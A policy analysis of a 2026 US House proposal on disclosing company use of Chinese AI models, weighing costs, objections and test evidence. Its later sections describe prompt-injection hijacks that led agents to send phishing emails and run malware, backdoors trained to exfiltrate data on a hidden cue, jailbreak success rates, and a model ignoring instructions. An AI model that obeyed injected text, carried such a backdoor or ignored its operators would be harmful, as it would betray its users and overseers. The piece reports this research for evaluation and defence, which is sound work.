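The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen see the same pattern in drones made by the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies already relied on them by December 2025, when the government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models.

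The Huawei comparison explains well how a risky product can spread. Each buyer saves money while much of the security risk falls on other people, so buyers have little reason to pay more for a safer product. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, made this point about AI to Smalley, predicting that companies would "as always" ignore security to spend less at the start. The Huawei episode also shows that a warning alone may not change what companies buy, which is a reason to act early but also to doubt that a website notice would be enough.

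The comparison is less convincing as a guide to what removal would involve, because a downloaded model differs from a piece of network equipment in several ways:

| | Huawei or ZTE equipment | Chinese model on an American server |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with the supplier | Usually continues, for updates and repairs | Not needed after the download |
| Payment to the supplier | The carrier buys the equipment | Often none |
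| Finding it | It sits at a physical site | It may have a new name and be part of another product |
| Replacing it | New equipment and a crew at each site | A new model, then fine-tuning and testing |
| Making more | The factory must build each unit | Anyone with the file can copy it |

Several of these differences make models less worrying. A carrier with Huawei equipment may have to let the supplier's software into its network for years, while Airbnb says it has no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer. Replacing a model also requires no new radios or visits to rural towers. The chairmen write that the switch can take months of work, which is a serious cost for a company but doesn't imply another $5 billion bill for taxpayers. Congress chose to fund the equipment programme, and it doesn't have to do the same for companies like Airbnb or DoorDash.

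Renamed models are harder to find than radios, as the chairmen emphasise. Chinese telecoms companies have kept footholds in American networks despite federal crackdowns, according to an August House investigation described in *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If officials struggle to trace companies with cables and equipment in known places, they will probably find it harder to trace files that anyone can copy. The Huawei comparison therefore supports keeping records of where Chinese models are more than it supports expecting a very expensive removal.

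### The restrictions that would follow

The chairmen make 12 recommendations in five groups. These cover building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, imposing costs on copying, and setting lasting rules with allies. The main proposals are:

- an American initiative to develop open-weight models
- a standard for recording where models come from, and an AI bill of materials listing the models inside a product
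- systematic government evaluation of Chinese models
- a bar on Chinese models in federal systems and federal contract work, with a narrow process for granting exceptions
- a bar on Chinese models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The chairmen also want more scrutiny of American companies that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories. According to Bot Mutiny, the report cites a Forbes estimate that these sales total about $500 million a year.

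The two bars would change what companies may do, and the committees made them the main message. Garbarino's press release, which Targeted News Service republished, described the report in its headline as "urging removal" of the models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure. The recommendations have no legal force until Congress or an agency acts. They also come from two Republican chairmen, so they don't show that Democrats on the committees agree.

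The effect of a contracting ban on business would depend on its wording. Suppose a software company earns 2% of its revenue from a federal contract and its programmers use Kimi on every project. A ban on using Chinese models in contract work would require the company to keep Kimi off the federal project. Cotton's proposal, which would ban contractors from using the models, could require it to give up Kimi altogether. Many companies might then drop Chinese models to keep a small amount of government business, and the effect could approach that of a general ban.

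Either version would depend on good information. A contractor can't honestly promise that its product contains no Chinese model unless its suppliers have told it which models they used. Disclosure is therefore a practical first step towards a bar, but it would need to be a detailed record passed from supplier to buyer. A sentence on a company's website would do little to help a contracting officer check a product that contains several models.

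Two bills in Congress take approaches other than disclosure. H.R. 8283, from Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, deals with distillation. A draft would have directed the government to identify organisations in China and Russia that improperly copied American models, and to consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or sanctioning them under a 1977 emergency powers law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The penalties would apply to the developers, and American companies that used their models would not have to disclose anything.

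The other bill, which was advancing in Congress in early September, would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of using Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Its aim is closest to that of the disclosure plan, but the government would issue the warning instead of requiring each company to publish a notice. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

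### Informing customers and shaming companies

A disclosure rule can give people useful information, or it can shame companies into changing a choice. These aims would lead to different rules, though supporters often speak as if they were the same.

The Chinese origin of Composer 2, a model in Anysphere's Cursor, became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Business customers who cared about this had no easy way to learn it before buying. A rule to inform them would require vendors to name the base model, describe their changes to it and state where the model runs. Buyers would need this information in contracts and product documents before they built their work around the tool.

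Airbnb's customers need different information. A guest who asks the assistant for a refund may want to know whether anyone in China can read the conversation. A notice could explain that the assistant runs on a modified version of Qwen in an American data centre and that Alibaba receives no messages. This would reassure many people. The committees themselves accept that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that customers' data will go directly to China, IANS reported.

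That reassurance would make shaming less effective. If officials want Airbnb to stop using Qwen, a brief notice that it "uses Chinese AI" would serve them better, because readers might imagine a greater danger than Airbnb's arrangement creates. Officials trying to shame companies would also concentrate on famous brands, which have more to lose from bad publicity, while officials trying to inform people would give at least as much attention to a little-known business that sent medical records to a server in China.

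In their own publicity, the committees have leaned towards shaming companies. When they opened their investigation in April, before Airbnb and Anysphere had answered their questions, they declared that the companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026). Seven months later, Bot Mutiny found no allegation of lawbreaking in roughly the first 20 of the final report's 50 pages. The press release for that report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), was nevertheless subtitled "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models".

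Airbnb's reply to Reuters suggests that companies feel this pressure. Airbnb stressed that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models" and that it used only a few Chinese ones. It would have had less reason to stress this if it saw no harm in being known for using Qwen.

The government is also an important audience for the chairmen's purposes, and it may need information that should not be public. To prepare for a ban on Chinese models in critical infrastructure, officials would have to know which models electricity and water companies use, which versions, and in which systems. If the companies published those details, attackers could use them to look for weaknesses. A confidential report to a regulator would avoid that danger and still tell officials where the models are, but it would not expose the companies to public shame.

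## The case against disclosure

Airbnb and the Chinese Embassy responded directly to the disclosure plan, but most of the published criticism predates it. The start-ups, developers and Chinese officials who said the most were reacting to earlier events, such as talk of bans and sanctions or the congressional investigation. Some of their arguments apply equally to a website notice, but others are much weaker against it because a company that posts a notice can keep using its model.

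### The companies' objection

Airbnb told Reuters that the few Chinese models it used were all open-source and ran only through approved service providers in the United States, "keeping data and operations separate and protected", according to AsiaOne's copy of the story. Airbnb did not say it opposed disclosure, but its statement suggests an objection. Many customers who read that a company uses Chinese AI will assume that someone in China can see their messages. If Alibaba receives no data, the notice would alarm them about something that isn't happening.

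Thomson Reuters's spokesperson added that the company had retrained Qwen to meet its own standards for safety, accuracy and neutrality. If the retraining worked, the model's origin is a poor guide to how it now behaves.

The chairmen reply that data is only part of the problem. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's report, they write that a company that adopts a model also takes in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". Hosting a model in the US doesn't change how it behaves, and retraining may change its behavior only partly. Customers could reasonably care about this even if their messages never left the US.

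DoorDash's choices also complicate the companies' case. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DoorDash's leaders planned to keep the most sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. If American hosting removed every concern, the company would have less reason to divide its work this way. It may find American models better at the harder tasks, but the division suggests that a model's origin still matters to at least one company that knows these models well.

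Airbnb's assurances are hard to check from outside. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. The chairmen gave that remark as their main reason for investigating, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A year after Chesky's remark, Airbnb said its AI activity ran "overwhelmingly" on American models. Both statements can be true, since Airbnb may have changed its mix of models, or Qwen may do much of the customer service while American models do most of everything else. Airbnb didn't say whether it was counting models, tokens or tasks.

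DoorDash told CNBC in the summer that it looked forward to discussing its use of "American-developed frontier models and open-weight models" with the committees, Global Times reported. The phrase omits the origin of the open-weight models, which suggests that DoorDash already expected the word "Chinese" to harm the company. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere did not immediately answer Smalley's questions about the House report.

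A longer notice with the model's name and where it runs would correct the false impression about data, but some stigma would probably remain. Governments usually require warnings about things they consider harmful, so customers may treat any required notice as a warning, whatever its wording. The notices could also mislead customers who compare companies. Airbnb would have to post one for a model that sends nothing to its developer, while a rival could send every customer message to an American AI company without having to tell anyone.

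### Start-ups and developers of open models

On 22 July 2026, nearly 200 companies wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and OSTP director Michael Kratsios through a new group, the Little Tech Association. The signatories included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. They warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). They asked for targeted safeguards instead, and wanted both strong American open models and "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" (HSToday, *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*).

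A disclosure rule would preserve that access, and some signatories might accept it as a targeted safeguard, so the letter doesn't show that they oppose disclosure. Their argument applies to disclosure only if the stigma is strong enough to have the same effect as a ban.

Disclosure might push small companies to stop using Chinese models. Many start-ups sell software to larger businesses, whose security staff could respond to the notice by asking for more paperwork or refusing to buy. Airbnb can afford lawyers to handle this, but a company of five people may find it easier to change models. At the average prices in the Menlo Ventures survey, a company that processes 10 billion tokens a month would pay about $1,300 for an open model and $7,000 for a closed one. The extra $5,700 a month could pay much of an employee's salary at a start-up.

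Stigma could also raise prices for companies that have never used a Chinese model. *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Tang, 2026) argues that limits on Chinese models would strengthen the leading American developers and give them less reason to cut prices. It appeared in Science and Technology Daily, a state-run Chinese newspaper with an interest in that conclusion, but cheap rivals do tend to push prices down. A disclosure notice would have a smaller effect than a ban, and American developers would still compete with one another.

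Large American technology companies have defended open models too. On 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft, and including Palantir and Meta, urged policymakers to promote them, Fortune (2026) reported. In their letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, the companies argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without "paying frontier-model prices". Several of the companies would profit from wider use of open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. Their argument is about open models in general, so much of it is compatible with a rule that discouraged the use of China's Qwen but not Nvidia's Nemotron.

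Another objection is that stigma would make companies more secretive. The congressional investigation gives some support to this. Chesky's public remark drew attention to Airbnb, and in their July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen cited a social media post by the company's co-founder, Andy Fang, about giving lower-level work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. An executive who followed these cases might well decide to say less. Thomson Reuters and Harvey announced their use of Chinese models voluntarily, but other companies may not do the same if such announcements bring bad publicity.

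Unlike informal pressure, a legal duty would make it unlawful for a company to stay silent. But the duty would help only if somebody could detect violations, which is difficult when a company can download a model and rename it. If few offenders were caught, honest companies would post notices and lose customers to rivals that hid the same models. Bresnick, an analyst whose views Fortune reported, worried more about start-ups quietly adopting Chinese models than about large companies. Supporters can fairly answer that this secrecy already exists and is a reason to have a rule.

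Finally, a notice would not give companies a better American model to use. In testimony to the House select committee in April, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, instead suggested giving American laboratories financial or other incentives to develop open models. Some companies have a reason besides price to want such models, because a model they have downloaded can't be withdrawn at short notice. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand warned that customers abroad would turn to Chinese or other foreign systems if leading American models could be withdrawn in this way, according to Fortune.

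The chairmen accept much of this argument. According to the House Select Committee on China, their investigation considered whether American policy did enough to keep companies from having to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. The chairmen also recommend a national effort to build open models. They differ from the objectors mainly in wanting to pressure companies before those models are ready.

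Disclosure might help a little by creating demand for American open models, such as Meta's Muse Glimmer or Reflection AI's Beam. But a company that gave up Qwen might choose a closed American model, which would give developers no new reason to publish their weights.

### A rule covering every model's origin

One way to reduce the stigma would be to make companies disclose the origin of every AI model they use, whether American, Chinese or French. No company or start-up group appears to have publicly proposed this in response to the November plan. The closest proposal is the chairmen's AI bill of materials, since IANS's account of it mentions no limit to Chinese models.

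A notice under such a rule could name the original model and its developer, the company that modified it, and the place where it runs. Anysphere would have had to tell Cursor's customers about Kimi before an outside developer discovered it, and a competitor that used Claude would have had to disclose that too. Customers could still avoid Chinese models, and they could also see which companies sent their data to an outside model developer.

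Requiring companies to disclose their use of all AI models, including American ones, would answer the complaint that the government was singling out Chinese models, but the rule would be much broader. Every company that used an American chatbot on its website might need a notice, which would conflict with the administration's opposition to AI regulation. People might also overlook the warnings about Chinese models among thousands of routine notices, which would undermine officials' efforts to discourage the use of those models.

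Start-ups might not welcome a neutral rule either. It would reduce the stigma of using Chinese models, but it would also create paperwork for start-ups that don't use them. Congress or an agency could exempt small companies, but that would exempt the start-ups whose undisclosed use of Chinese models worried Bresnick. A narrower rule would require vendors to tell their business customers which models a product contains. That might be a reasonable compromise, because it would give buyers the information when they need it without requiring a public notice from every company that uses the product.

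### Beijing's objection and possible retaliation

The Chinese Embassy's complaint that Washington was politicising technology repeated one that China's Commerce Ministry had made at greater length on 27 July, after American officials threatened sanctions over distillation. The state news agency Xinhua published the ministry's statement as *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of inventing reasons to stigmatise Chinese companies and cited the American start-ups' letter as evidence that Washington was ignoring its own industry.

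The ministry also argued that Chinese models had come out very soon after the American models they had supposedly copied. Close release dates leave less time for copying, but a developer could still have trained on an earlier American model. The ministry added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but it did not name any.

When the House committees wrote to DoorDash that summer, the state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, called the investigation "brazen interference in companies' normal commercial decisions". Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute called such policies protectionist. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies pointed out that companies can host open models themselves, which is also Airbnb's defence. A state newspaper has reason to choose experts who agree with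 the government, so their agreement is weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think.

Beijing's objection to the plan's motive has some merit, because the plan's reported aim went beyond giving consumers neutral information. But Beijing also treats advanced AI as a matter of national security. On 16 October it proposed to ban or restrict exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI (Chan Ho-him, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Associated Press, 2026). This makes it hard for Beijing to argue that Washington's security concerns are only a pretext.

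The October proposal could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. It names no models, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. China's Commerce Ministry presented the proposal as routine and not directed at any country, according to *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) by Yicai Global, which belongs to a state-owned media group. The proposal came five weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese developers of copying, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was retaliation.

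China's proposed controls on AI exports show how Beijing could retaliate if it chose to. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was making clear it could cut off open models, though it was not doing so. The controls would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through application programming interfaces (APIs), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's computers, often the developer's. American companies might then be able to use the newest Chinese models only by sending data to the developer, and would lose the arrangement that Airbnb relies on to protect its customers.

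Beijing seems unlikely to go that far over a website notice. In July the Commerce Ministry promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantially harmed China's interests, but it was responding to a threat of sanctions. The Foreign Ministry's response was milder when the American agencies published their accusations in September. Its spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the report, and said that China's progress came from self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Phoenix TV's *美国指责中国AI公司“蒸馏”美企大模型，外交部回应* (2026).

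A notice would also cost Chinese developers little direct income, since companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash pay them nothing. China could require its own companies to disclose their use of American models, but the leading American developers already block access from China. As of early December, Beijing does not appear to have announced any countermeasure to the plan.

### Objections that better drafting would meet

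Several of these objections concern the kind of notice that Reuters described, and changes to the rule would meet them at least in part:

| Objection | Possible change | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Customers will wrongly think their data goes to China | State where the model runs and who receives the data | Some customers will see any notice as a warning |
| The rule singles out Chinese models | Cover models from every country | Many more companies must comply |
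| Small companies will bear the greatest burden | Exempt them, or give them a standard form | Exempt companies can keep their use quiet |
| Companies will hide their use | Make vendors tell buyers, and penalise false statements | Downloaded models are hard to trace |

Other objections would apply to any disclosure rule. A company that is free to choose its software and has made a model safe can argue that the public has no more need to know the model's origin than the make of the company's servers. Xiang's complaint about interference in commercial decisions is much the same. Companies might also object that the government has no right to make them speak at all, which is a constitutional question. A neutral rule would remove Beijing's complaint about unequal treatment, but Beijing would probably still object if American officials said openly that they hoped the rule would drive customers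 away from Chinese models.

Another objection is that companies lack a good American alternative to Chinese models. Better wording in the notices can't solve that problem, but people can raise it and still support disclosure, since Congress could fund American open models and require notices at the same time. If Congress required only the notices, a start-up that depends on Kimi would face the stigma now and might wait years for a comparable American model.

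## Whether a Chinese model is a risk on American servers

Running a Chinese model on American servers largely resolves the worry about where customers' data goes, but not the House chairmen's worry about how the model behaves. If training has made a model likely to avoid certain political subjects or to obey instructions from strangers, a downloaded copy will behave the same way on an American server as on a Chinese one.

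Much of the public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models and is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, but its coverage is patchy. By June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months after the models' release, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation. CAISI has since assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 and, with its British counterpart, Moonshot's Kimi K3. None of these reports is mainly about Qwen, the model Airbnb uses.

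### Data reaching China

For a chatbot that only writes answers, American hosting removes the risk that the model's developer will collect customers' messages. Weights can't send data by themselves, and the company using the model or its hosting provider controls the software that runs them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service.

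An agent is a harder case because if it can send emails or open web pages, it can also send data out of an American server. It might do so because an outsider has tricked it or because someone planted that behaviour during training. The company can reduce this risk by limiting which addresses the agent may contact and which records it may read. For example, an assistant that can look up only one guest's booking can leak very little data. The same precautions make sense for an American model.

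### Censored and slanted answers

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. On one set of questions, though, V3.1 echoed misleading party claims in only 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

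The language of the question made a bigger difference for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released that November. CAISI found that the model's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little censorship in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these scores can't be compared directly with the September ones. They suggest that a company that tests its assistant only in English could miss most of the problem for its Chinese-speaking customers.

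American hosting doesn't remove this censorship, at least in R1. When the security company CrowdStrike ran R1's raw weights, without any of the filters in DeepSeek's own app, the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing has banned. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan and then refused to carry it out. Western models almost always produced the code.

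CNAS argues that the models' ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party "is deepening with every new model". CAISI's results don't clearly support that. Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored in Chinese as the older R1-0528, and CAISI called it relatively uncensored in English. There is little public evidence about the newest models, since CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 did not cover censorship.

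Chinese models are particularly prone to repeating the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and Chinese law gives developers a reason to train them to do so by requiring AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". But other models have slants too. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested models on more than 400 international crisis scenarios and found that DeepSeek leaned towards aggressive responses, as did Google's Gemini and a small version of Meta's Llama. An article by Uren (2025) is headlined "DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line".

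How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. Airbnb guests asking for refunds will rarely ask about Taiwan's status, but a lawyer researching forced labour in Xinjiang could get a worse answer without noticing. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, says it retrained Qwen partly to make it neutral. Fine-tuning is a sensible remedy for a slant that testers can measure, and the best evidence that it worked would be test scores from before and after, in both Chinese and English.

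### Insecure code

CrowdStrike also found that R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that the party considers sensitive. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), its researchers took 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details, such as that the code was for a company in Taiwan or a group run by Uyghurs. They tried 121 variations of each task and sent each one five times, for a total of 30,250 requests per model.

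R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added details, and in 27.2% when the researchers said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which amounts to about eight more flawed programs in every hundred.

In a follow-up test, the researchers asked R1 for a complete web application for Uyghurs. R1 produced a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and see users' data. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's site produced much milder flaws.

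The main result is fairly convincing. Another AI model graded the code and identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 samples that a human had also graded. Random grading errors would tend to hide a difference between the groups, although the word "Tibet" might conceivably have influenced the grader too. Some large gaps would appear by chance among 121 variations, but chance would not easily explain why Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong all had the same effect.

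CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's line had given these words negative associations, which affected unrelated work, but it did not have enough information to establish the cause.

The effect can also appear in models without a Chinese base. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model, a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. CrowdStrike also thought other developers' models might have their own trigger words.

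R1 dates from January 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test for Kimi K3 or Qwen 3.8-Max. Programmers who use Cursor's Kimi-based model therefore can't tell from this study whether it has the same problem. For most companies, the more useful finding is that 19% of R1's programs had a vulnerability even when the prompt didn't mention politics, though R1 was a capable coding model for its time. A company that reviews and scans its code before using it will catch many of these flaws, whatever caused them.

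### Instructions hidden in emails and documents

An agent that reads emails or documents may come across text an attacker wrote for it, such as an instruction to forward a password. If the agent treats this text as a request from its user, the attacker has hijacked it. This is a risk for any company whose agent reads messages from strangers and can act on them, for instance by issuing refunds.

CAISI's tests of September 2025 produced the most quoted statistic about Chinese models: agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details. CNAS repeated the figure in June 2026 in the present tense, as if it applied to DeepSeek agents in general rather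 than to agents built on a model from May 2025.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Participants succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once. The researchers then ran a selection of the successful attacks against all the models.

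*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) adds a test of five models, three of them small open-weight ones, which the researchers attacked through instructions hidden in technical documents. The three tests used different attacks, so the percentages are only comparable within each row:

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Competition, share of attempts that succeeded | Kimi K2 Thinking 4.8% | Claude Opus 4.5 0.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.5% |
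| Rerun of successful attacks | Qwen3 VL 53%, Kimi K2 Thinking 30% | Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Gemini 3 Pro 16%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Amazon Nova 1 Premier 51% |
| Hidden instructions in technical documents | Qwen2.5-7B 89.7% | Claude Sonnet 5 10.7%, GPT-4o 55.8%, Llama-3.1-8B 85.5% |

A model's country of origin does not predict these results well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst in the competition, and in the rerun Amazon's Nova was almost as easy to hijack as Qwen. Among the small open-weight models, Qwen was only slightly weaker than Llama, and the French Mistral-7B was close behind at 83.8%. Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models were generally less robust than closed ones, and concluded that a developer's training methods mattered more than a model's general ability.

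Anthropic proposed the competition and helped write the paper, and its models came out best. But the organisers hid the models' names from participants, so the attackers are unlikely to have favoured any company. They also asked vendors to turn off any extra filters, so the results reflect the models themselves.

These success rates are probably higher than a company would see in practice, because participants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Even so, if an assistant received 100 attacks of this quality a day, a 0.5% success rate would mean one hijacking every two days, and a 4.8% rate about five a day.

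At least one newer Chinese model has done much better. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, hiding them in emails, calendar events and documents, and none succeeded. It then used software to search for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but fewer than the closed American models. That second test covered only one type of attack, and the closed American models had their developers' filters switched on while GLM-5.2 ran without any. A company might reduce the difference by adding its own filters.

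Resistance to publicly known attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't make a model safe from a determined attacker. Dziemian and colleagues note that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten systems that previously had a 0% attack success rate. They recommend limiting what an agent can do and keeping untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides on actions. A company can do both with any model, Chinese or American.

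### Behaviour planted in training

The most alarming possibility is a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model to appear only in response to a particular cue. The House chairmen warn, in the words of the House Homeland Security Committee's report, that Chinese models can differ from others "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Research supports the general point that testing can miss such behaviour. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to be helpful during testing and harmful when the context changed, for example when a different year appeared in their instructions. Such a model can pass a standard safety test because the testers never supply the cue.

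A backdoor could also defeat the main benefit of American hosting. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent to send data to an outsider when it met an ordinary-looking cue. The user saw the same answer whether or not this happened. A company that didn't know the cue couldn't filter it out of the input, but it might stop the leak by checking the agent's actions or blocking connections to unknown addresses.

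Methods for finding backdoors are improving. Microsoft researchers built a scanner that can detect a backdoor even if its users don't know the cue or the harmful behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with planted backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Because the test included only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in five.

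The scanner's results also come from tests on backdoors that always produce the same output. It was less reliable on models that researchers had trained to write insecure code, whose output varies more. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has more than 140 times as many. An attacker who knew how the scanner worked might be able to design a backdoor it would miss.

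Another method gives testers a hint about which subjects to examine more closely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a Llama model that researchers had trained to turn hostile whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most suspicious, although none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

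Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes that ordinary safety training can leave one in place, although more specialised training has reduced the risk in experiments. When Airbnb or Thomson Reuters adapts Qwen to its own work, it may accidentally weaken any hidden behaviour, but it can't assume that it has.

All these experiments used backdoors that researchers had planted. They show that someone could put one in a model and that testers might not find it. There appears to be no public evidence that a major Chinese developer has done so. CrowdStrike's study of R1 comes closest, but its researchers thought deliberate sabotage unlikely. The House report has a classified annex, so officials may know more than they have published. For now, the public case rests on what Chinese developers could do and on Beijing's power over them.

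That power is the strongest reason to treat Chinese models differently. Any developer could plant a backdoor, and so could anyone who publishes a modified version of a model, but a Chinese company would find it harder to refuse an order from its government to plant one. CNAS similarly traces the most serious risks to China's political system. But publishing backdoored weights would be a risky way to carry out such an order. Researchers everywhere could examine the file for years, the developer could not withdraw the copies, and a single confirmed discovery would ruin its business abroad.

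Senator Cotton's complaint that auditing gives only limited assurance is therefore fair. It is a good reason to keep any model of doubtful origin away from power stations and military networks, where one failure could be disastrous, but it matters less for an assistant that can do little more than book holidays.

### Attackers who use Chinese models

Many of the most worrying test results concern what criminals or foreign spies could do with a Chinese model. A notice from Airbnb that it uses such a model would not stop them, just as it would not have stopped the South Korean bank attacks.

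CAISI and the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026, using a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small and poorly protected organisations.

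Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed soon after, and CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. It completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got around the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They also note that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

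Safeguards offer little protection in any open-weight model, because people who have the weights can remove the safeguards. Attackers are also waiting less time for open-weight models to match the hacking ability of the best closed models. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

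Weak safeguards matter less to a company that uses the model for its own work. In CAISI's 2025 tests, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick to get around its refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. A customer could try the same trick on a company's support assistant and get it to write something embarrassing or dangerous, but the company can filter requests and answers.

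The two kinds of risk combine when a company gives a capable agent access to its internal network. An outsider who hijacks that agent can use its hacking ability from inside the company's defences. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, which would be a problem even without an attacker. The company's customers would learn little about the danger from a notice naming the model, because the danger depends mostly on what the company allows the agent to do.

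## What would count as a Chinese model, and who could check

The government would have to define a Chinese model before it could require companies to disclose that they use one. This is difficult for models like Composer 2, the coding model that Anysphere sells inside Cursor. Anysphere, an American company, trained and named the model but started from a Chinese company's weights, and its customers learned of this by accident.

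### How Composer 2's origin became public

Anysphere launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. It described the model as the product of "continued pretraining" and reinforcement learning, but didn't say whose model it had continued to train, according to VibecodedThis' *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed.

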